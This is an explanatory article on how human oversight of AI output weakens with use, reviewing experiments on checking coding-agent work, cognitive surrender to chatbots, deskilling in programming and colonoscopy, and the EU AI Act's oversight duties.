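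Several interviewees had stayed busy without evaluating anything. One described long exchanges with an agent in which the user wrote little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another looked at a few functions and carried on without reading the code. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Their length is too, because someone who knows exactly what they want can also write a short prompt.

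Some people knew they were not checking, and one called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised it only later. One started verifying again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

In the interviews, people said they check less. The researchers then ran an experiment to test how well people check.

### Thirty-six programmers and an unreliable agent

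Most of the experiment's 36 participants rated their skill in the programming language Python as intermediate. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, such as merging overlapping class times or working out what a member owed. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

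Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the automatic checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

In the billing task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's charges, but the agent's version did not. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this error. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the program would report a balance of $50 instead of zero.

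Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three aspects of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements or running tests.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

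### Plenty of checks, few that could find the defect

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect: 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the experiment, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second.

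The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory checks, so a company that counted tests and messages would have recorded some oversight nearly every time. The most common failure was a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs). These participants left the agent to judge much of its own work, like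 the BCG consultants who asked GPT-4 whether it was sure.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than people who rated themselves lower, so a manager could not use the ratings to compare two employees. Participants also rated themselves after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

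Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Part of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so it does not follow that five more minutes would have been enough to find a defect. Measurements of eye movements and heart activity did not reliably predict who would succeed.

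Extra time would probably have helped more with some defects than with others. Participants spent about six minutes on average on the billing task, and 9 of 12 fixed the defect. They spent almost nine minutes on the timetable task, but only 1 of 12 fixed its defect. The agent's code had merged back-to-back classes, and a test would reveal this only if it included a class that began at the exact minute another ended. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

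More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so people who use an agent may produce code they cannot evaluate and not realize that they can't.

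The experiment is mainly relevant to one of the three meanings of erosion, checking worse. It shows that people often check badly, but not that they used to check better. Some beginners may have been unable to find the defects at all, but they had probably never learned how.

### The effect of a visible failure

Overall, a failed check did not make participants more careful afterwards, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to. Each participant encountered one silent defect and one visible failure in each half of the experiment. Participants fixed 14 of the 36 silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half, and 14 of the 35 that came after it.

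Timing seemed to matter, however. When the silent defect came directly after the visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a visible failure prompts closer scrutiny, and that a single success may be enough to end it.

They call this evidence suggestive, and it is weak. The 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 from only six. The two groups' counts also add up to 13 fixed defects, but the reported total for silent defects after a visible failure is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's score rises from 1 of 11 to 2 of 11.

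A short-lived effect would not fully explain the numbers. If participants had just returned to their usual habits after a success, they should have fixed about 39% of the defects, the rate when the silent defect came first, but the six people fixed 9%. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty, but with so few people, a few weak or tired participants could account for much of it. The comparison is also less clear because everybody had already seen a visible failure by the second half.

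### Better results in the second half

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first half of the experiment and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about nine tasks out of ten in both halves, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second half, compared with 31% in the first. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked later tasks more thoroughly.

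This counts against the idea that oversight inevitably declines with continued use of an AI system, but the study's conditions favoured improvement. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants never had the long run of good results that led one of the interviewees to stop checking. Participants were also given a list of the defects they had just missed, which programmers don't get in ordinary work. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice with this kind of task may explain some of the gain.

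Confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. Participants caught more defects in the second half but were still confident about most of the ones they missed.

### Cognitive surrender

The programmers in the experiment usually tried to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) focus on people who don't try. They call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own without forming an independent view. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for when the person keeps thinking and uses the AI as an aid.

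Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which operates outside the brain and can support the other two or replace them. They tested this idea in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

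In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their accuracy rose much less, from about 46% to about 51%, averaged across the puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

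Across all the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures cover only the trials on which participants consulted the chatbot, and often they did not. In the first experiment, they consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles it would get wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles it would get wrong. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026), an essay for software engineers, omits this condition and applies the 73% figure to all trials on which the AI was wrong.

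### Payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles and rarely rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot and found the right one.

In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
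|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers. People also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. At least some of those who would otherwise have accepted a wrong answer could therefore catch it, but would have missed it because they weren't checking.

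Even so, participants who received payment and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave always combined the two measures, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. In terms of the checking rule, payment made errors more costly, and feedback showed people that the chatbot made them.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to do so.

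### How much of this is surrender?

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave, not from how they reached them. This is a problem because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one. Suppose a participant concludes that the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot to make sure, and gets the same answer. Shaw and Nave would count this as surrender, although the participant had reached the answer independently and tried to check it.

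The drop in accuracy is a better guide to the harm than how often people followed wrong answers. In the first experiment, a wrong chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points. If it affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, the drop on those was about 27 points. This is a large effect, but far smaller than the 80% rate at which people followed wrong answers, because many of them would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

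It may also be reasonable to follow a chatbot that is usually right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to address this objection by choosing questions their AI model nearly always got wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline to answer.

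In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have declined. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

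In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but people with AI still rarely said they did not know. The payment came without feedback, which suggests that incentives alone can help a little.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on such poor advice cannot be sensible delegation. But the participants did not know the advice was poor, and someone who has found chatbots useful for questions about films may reasonably expect another useful answer. The experiments show more clearly that people took the AI's answer as a reason to feel sure, even when they had no other evidence for it.

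Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, object to the term "cognitive surrender". They argue that it describes ordinary deference, such as when patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would produce much the same results. They also find the name "System 3" misleading, because people can surrender only to something outside their own minds. They support a rival theory, in which AI acts as a "System 0" that shapes what people see before they start to think.

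Some evidence counts against the prediction about human advisers. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. But those studies used other tasks, and neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave compared their AI with a human adviser who gave the same answers.

Whether this behaviour is new matters little for oversight. A patient may sensibly defer to a doctor, but no hospital would rely on that patient to check the diagnosis. Similarly, a loan officer who defers to the bank's software in this way is not overseeing it.

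Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also point out that Shaw and Nave studied people who chose to consult a chatbot about a single problem, whereas AI increasingly filters and summarises information before anyone asks. Marcoccia and colleagues partly tested this situation in their last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without payment, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people asking for advice.

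Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the puzzles offer "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. The experiments are only partial evidence of the first meaning of erosion, checking less, because they show that many people accept an AI's answer with little checking on a given day, not that they used to check more. Each participant completed a single session, and Shaw and Nave leave open whether people who use AI repeatedly come to trust it more or learn to spot its mistakes.

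## What continued use does to skill and attention

To show that people lose an ability by using AI, researchers have to test them without it, ideally both before and after they have used it. They need a comparison group that did the same work without AI, because people also get better or worse for other reasons, such as practice or fatigue. They also have to follow people for long enough, because a drop in performance just after people lose access to the AI may be gone by the next morning.

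Few studies do all of this. Randomized trials have a comparison group but tend to be short, while studies that last months or years usually lack one.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and they worked on three more problems alone. The comparison group did all 15 alone. Everyone could skip problems, and wrong answers weren't penalized. The session took about 13 minutes.

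The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions, five with AI and three without. These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone did unaided:

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
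| Solved, comparison group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, comparison group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Effect on solving (standard deviations) | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Effect on skipping (standard deviations) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI. That rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The gap in skipping was small enough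 to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People of different ability or diligence probably chose different ways of using the AI, so asking for answers may not explain the lower score. Those who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, although neither had received any help. The easy problems at the start did not reveal this difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis may not show cause and effect.

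The researchers suggest two reasons why people gave up more often. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than before and asking again becomes more appealing. They also lose the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. The experiments did not test either explanation, and there are simpler ones. The comparison group had just practised on a dozen similar problems, with the correct solution shown after each mistake. The AI group had suddenly lost a convenient tool and earned the same whether they tried or not.

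These experiments show missed practice or reduced willingness to try more than lost ability, since adults who learned fractions at school would not forget them in ten minutes. Reduced willingness could still affect oversight. If unaided work starts to feel harder, so will checking, and people will check less even with their skills intact. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect outlasts the session.

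### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

A longer experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who were still learning the material. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups. One practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and other traditional resources.

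According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, the practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in three grades. Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. Once the AI was removed, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, so a student who would have scored 60 would get about 50. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

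Practice scores were thus a very poor guide to learning. GPT Tutor more than doubled them, but its main benefit afterwards was that students avoided most of the harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base users copied flawed answers without understanding them, and that how much students thought they had learned did not match how they performed.

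Bastani and colleagues showed that the design of an assistant can matter as much as access to AI. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than one way, so the comparison can't separate the protection that came from withholding answers from the protection that came from the teachers' input. The students were still learning the material, so the 17% measures what they failed to learn.

### Programmers learning a new tool

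Professionals also have to learn on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though 29 had been coding for at least seven years. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

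Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin, who did this research at Anthropic, designed it with oversight in mind, so it tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the library's main concepts. They left out writing code because they expect it to matter less as AI does more of it. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not clearly faster.

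The groups were small enough for initial differences to matter. Six people in the group without AI got full marks on a preliminary quiz about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group. The researchers also told everyone to finish as quickly as possible, which may have encouraged people to delegate. Still, the screen recordings offer a plausible explanation for the gap, which is that programmers without AI ran into errors and learned how the library worked by having to resolve them.

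Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns among the AI users. In three, people asked about concepts, requested explanations or worked to understand the code after the AI wrote it, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People who delegated everything finished fastest but scored low. Only 26 people used AI, so each pattern describes just a few of them. They also chose their own approach, as the BCG consultants did.

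In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students took a quiz right after a programming session and again later. Students who used AI scored 89% on the programming tasks and those who didn't scored 69%, but the AI users did worse on both quizzes. Right after the session, 14 of the 29 AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 22 of the 26 others. Recalling a line doesn't show that a student understands it, and on one task the AI users had spent only half as long with the code as the others. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students using coding agents finished tasks without understanding the code.

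None of these programmers lost a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin cite a related finding by Wiles and colleagues that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which leaves its wearer no weaker than before when it comes off. But someone who relied on AI in this way may have agreed to supervise work that they can't do or judge alone.

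Evidence over several years is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer competitors who reached one of the two, a larger shift towards practice that suggested AI reliance was associated with better results when AI was forbidden. These competitors may have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But they had to be skilled to qualify, so the group would exclude anyone whose skills had suffered badly.

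### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of experienced workers losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

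*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

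Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. One large change came in January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), was among those who objected that the heavier workload could have affected the results. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

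The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. If the patients or the workload had changed, we would expect lower rates both with and without AI. The fall in the rate without AI was very uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. Centres that started with higher rates saw larger falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

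Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned the interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. They suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may put more attention into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They offer no measurements to support this. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

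Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and followed doctors until after the AI was gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. They counted the share in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

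| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors kept their skills, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was no sign that these doctors had kept the gain they made with AI.

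The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to exclude a modest decline among the experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight, because people who oversee an AI system normally keep using it.

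Pedersen and colleagues also cite *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study at a single centre. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates learned faster after the centre introduced AI, though over three years doctors may have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

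### Attention over eight years

People can keep a skill but stop using it. Most of the diabetes patients went from questioning their readings to waiting for alarms. Meng and colleagues call the end point "continued use with cognitive disengagement" and distinguish it from over-reliance, which typically means accepting a wrong recommendation. Disengaged patients interpret and question the data less than before, and this can happen even when every reading is correct. The manufacturer's records would not show the change, because the patient still wears the sensor and responds to alarms.

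The researchers counted a shift only if it persisted across at least two consecutive rounds of interviews, to avoid mistaking a busy month for a lasting change. The patient also had to describe the change in retrospect and act on it in different situations, such as at work or during illness. Two of the four patients with university degrees who finished the study never reached the last stage. Patients with little schooling tended to reach it sooner, but the groups were too small and differed too much in other ways to show that education was the reason.

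Responding to alarms can also become tiring. P26, who found the data excessive and sometimes contradictory, had begun to ignore all but the most serious alerts. So people may not stay attentive for long if their only role in a system is to react.

Meng and colleagues also interviewed 15 doctors, designers and vendors. One designer described turning "complex information into simple signals", and a vendor wanted to "minimize user operations". Patients who stopped interpreting their data were therefore using the devices much as the makers intended. Whether this counts as a decline in oversight depends on whether anyone still expected the patients to notice a faulty device.

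The study ran longer than the experiments, but it had no comparison group and did not test skill. It shows that patients interpreted their data less often, but does not establish that they lost the ability to do so. P9 returned to checking after the insulin overdose, which suggests that at least one patient could still interpret the data.

### Self-reports and brain recordings

Two other frequently cited studies offer weaker evidence about skill. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported less cognitive effort when they used generative AI. Such a survey can show how people experience their work but, as Shen and Tamkin point out, it may not capture what AI use causes. People may feel they think less because the AI has taken over tedious work, and they may not notice if their abilities are declining.

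In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used EEG sensors on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity while people wrote essays. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. EEG can show that brain activity differs when people write with AI, but less activity is expected whenever people offload work, and it does not show that they have lost the ability to write or judge an essay.

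### Doing a task and checking it

Most of these researchers measured whether people could do a task alone, which is related to overseeing an AI but not the same. Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Someone unsure how to work out 5/6 − 1/3 can still confirm the answer 1/2 by adding 1/3 and getting 5/6. Checking can also be harder, as when programmers must notice what is missing from code they did not write.

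Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest to measuring oversight, because it tested people's ability to read code and find errors. But it didn't test whether programmers would decide to look for errors in a working program, because anyone answering a debugging question knows there is an error to find.

In colonoscopy, the skills needed to do the task and to check the AI overlap more. A doctor overseeing the AI has to spot the growths it fails to mark, which takes much the same visual search skill as working without it. A real fall in unaided detection would therefore be a bad sign for oversight too. But Budzyń and colleagues measured detection on days when the AI was off, and doctors may search differently when they expect the software to help.

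Tests without AI can also miss what long-term users may learn about where a system tends to go wrong. That knowledge would help them check the system's output but not take an unaided exam. None of these researchers ran a direct test, which would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then give both groups AI output containing planted errors and count how many they found.

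Testing people without AI is most informative about the situation that worried Bainbridge, in which the machine fails and a person has to take over. If the software stops working partway through a morning of colonoscopies, the remaining patients depend on what their doctor can find without it.

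## The European legal duty to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require trained and competent people to oversee AI systems in areas where errors could seriously harm someone. It does not specify how an organisation should show that these people are still competent after the system has done most of the work for a year.

The Act calls such systems high-risk and puts them in two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, also includes decisions about eligibility for benefits in this group. The second covers AI used as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

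### What providers must make possible

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely too readily on its output (automation bias);
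- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Sterz and colleagues argued that an overseer needs power, knowledge, attention and a motive. Article 14 covers power and knowledge well, but it addresses attention only through awareness of automation bias and omits motive. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

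The article also requires only that overseers be *able* to do these things, so a provider could meet every item on the list even if no overseer ever rejected an output.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

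### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them.

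Article 26 requires monitoring of the AI system but not of the people who oversee it. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. An organisation that keeps them for only six months could not compare an overseer's work in the first week with the same person's work a year later.

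### The current timetable

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the amendment's preamble, the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

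Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a bank's loan-scoring system is lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design.

The amendment also weakened a broader duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to appoint competent overseers under Article 26.

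### A benefits official in the first week and after a year

Suppose a benefits office introduces a system in January 2028 that ranks disability claims by how likely they are to be valid. An official decides about 40 claims a day with the ranking on the screen. The office wants to prove that the official's oversight is real.

| Requirement | Evidence in the first week | Evidence after a year |
|---|---|---|
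| Understand the system and notice anomalies | The official can name the kinds of claim it ranks badly, such as those involving rare illnesses | The official noticed when an update made some rankings worse |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The official has had training and can describe the bias | The official still catches wrongly ranked claims |
| Interpret the output | The official knows that a low rank does not prove a claim is false | The official interprets new and unusual cases correctly |
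| Override the output | The override function works, and the official needs nobody's permission to use it | Past overrides were mostly justified, and nobody was penalised for them |
| Stop the system | In a drill, the office halts the system and handles claims in order of arrival | A second drill succeeds, and staff can still assess claims without a ranking |
| Competence, training, authority and support | Certificates, a job description and a manageable caseload | A new test of competence, and a caseload that still leaves time to read the claims |

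The office could collect most of the first week's evidence from documents and a short demonstration. After a year, it would need to know how well the official performs, and its ordinary records would be of little help. If the official overrode 8% of rankings in the first week and 1% a year later, the system may have improved, or the official may have stopped reading the claims. The office would learn of some wrongful refusals from successful appeals, but not every claimant who is wrongly refused will appeal.

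A better test would mix in past claims that experienced colleagues had already found to be wrongly ranked. If the official caught 28 of 40 such claims in the first week and 12 of 40 a year later, the drop would probably not be due to chance.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions retesting officials. The requirement arguably follows from their wording, because Article 14 requires effective oversight to be possible for as long as the system is in use, and an official who has lost the necessary competence no longer meets Article 26. But an office that never retests its officials is unlikely to discover that it is in breach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, expects that compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would cover most of the evidence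 the office needs in the first week, but very little of what it needs after a year.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think that a duty to oversee can do harm even when everybody complies with it. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that people are mostly unable to carry out the required oversight. Green also found that by relying on people to correct the algorithm anyway, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

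Suppose the benefits system ranks nearly everyone with a rare illness too low. If the system decided claims alone, the office would have to defend the ranking or fix it. When an official signs each decision, the office can say that a person reviews every claim, and blame that official when someone is wrongly refused, while the ranking stays unchanged.

The first flaw is not universal. People sometimes improve on an AI's decisions, as they did when identifying birds in one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled. An official who knows a lot about disability claims might do so too, but the office can't assume this without evidence, and Green objects to policies that do.

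Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should be mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved. The benefits office might test this by having its officials decide several hundred old claims, some with deliberately wrong rankings. If they missed most of the errors, the office would have to change the arrangement or give up the system.

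This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the system, instead of on claimants. But it would be slow and expensive, and a small agency might struggle to find enough old claims whose correct outcome is known. A trial before the launch would also test only people who are new to the system, so it could not reveal a later decline in their checking. The office would have to repeat the trial with officials who had used the ranking for a year or more.

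Green wrote before the EU adopted the Act and discussed only the 2021 proposal. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, so it does not rely on oversight alone. But like the policies Green examined, Article 14 does not require anyone to show in advance that the overseers can do the job.

### The oversight paradox

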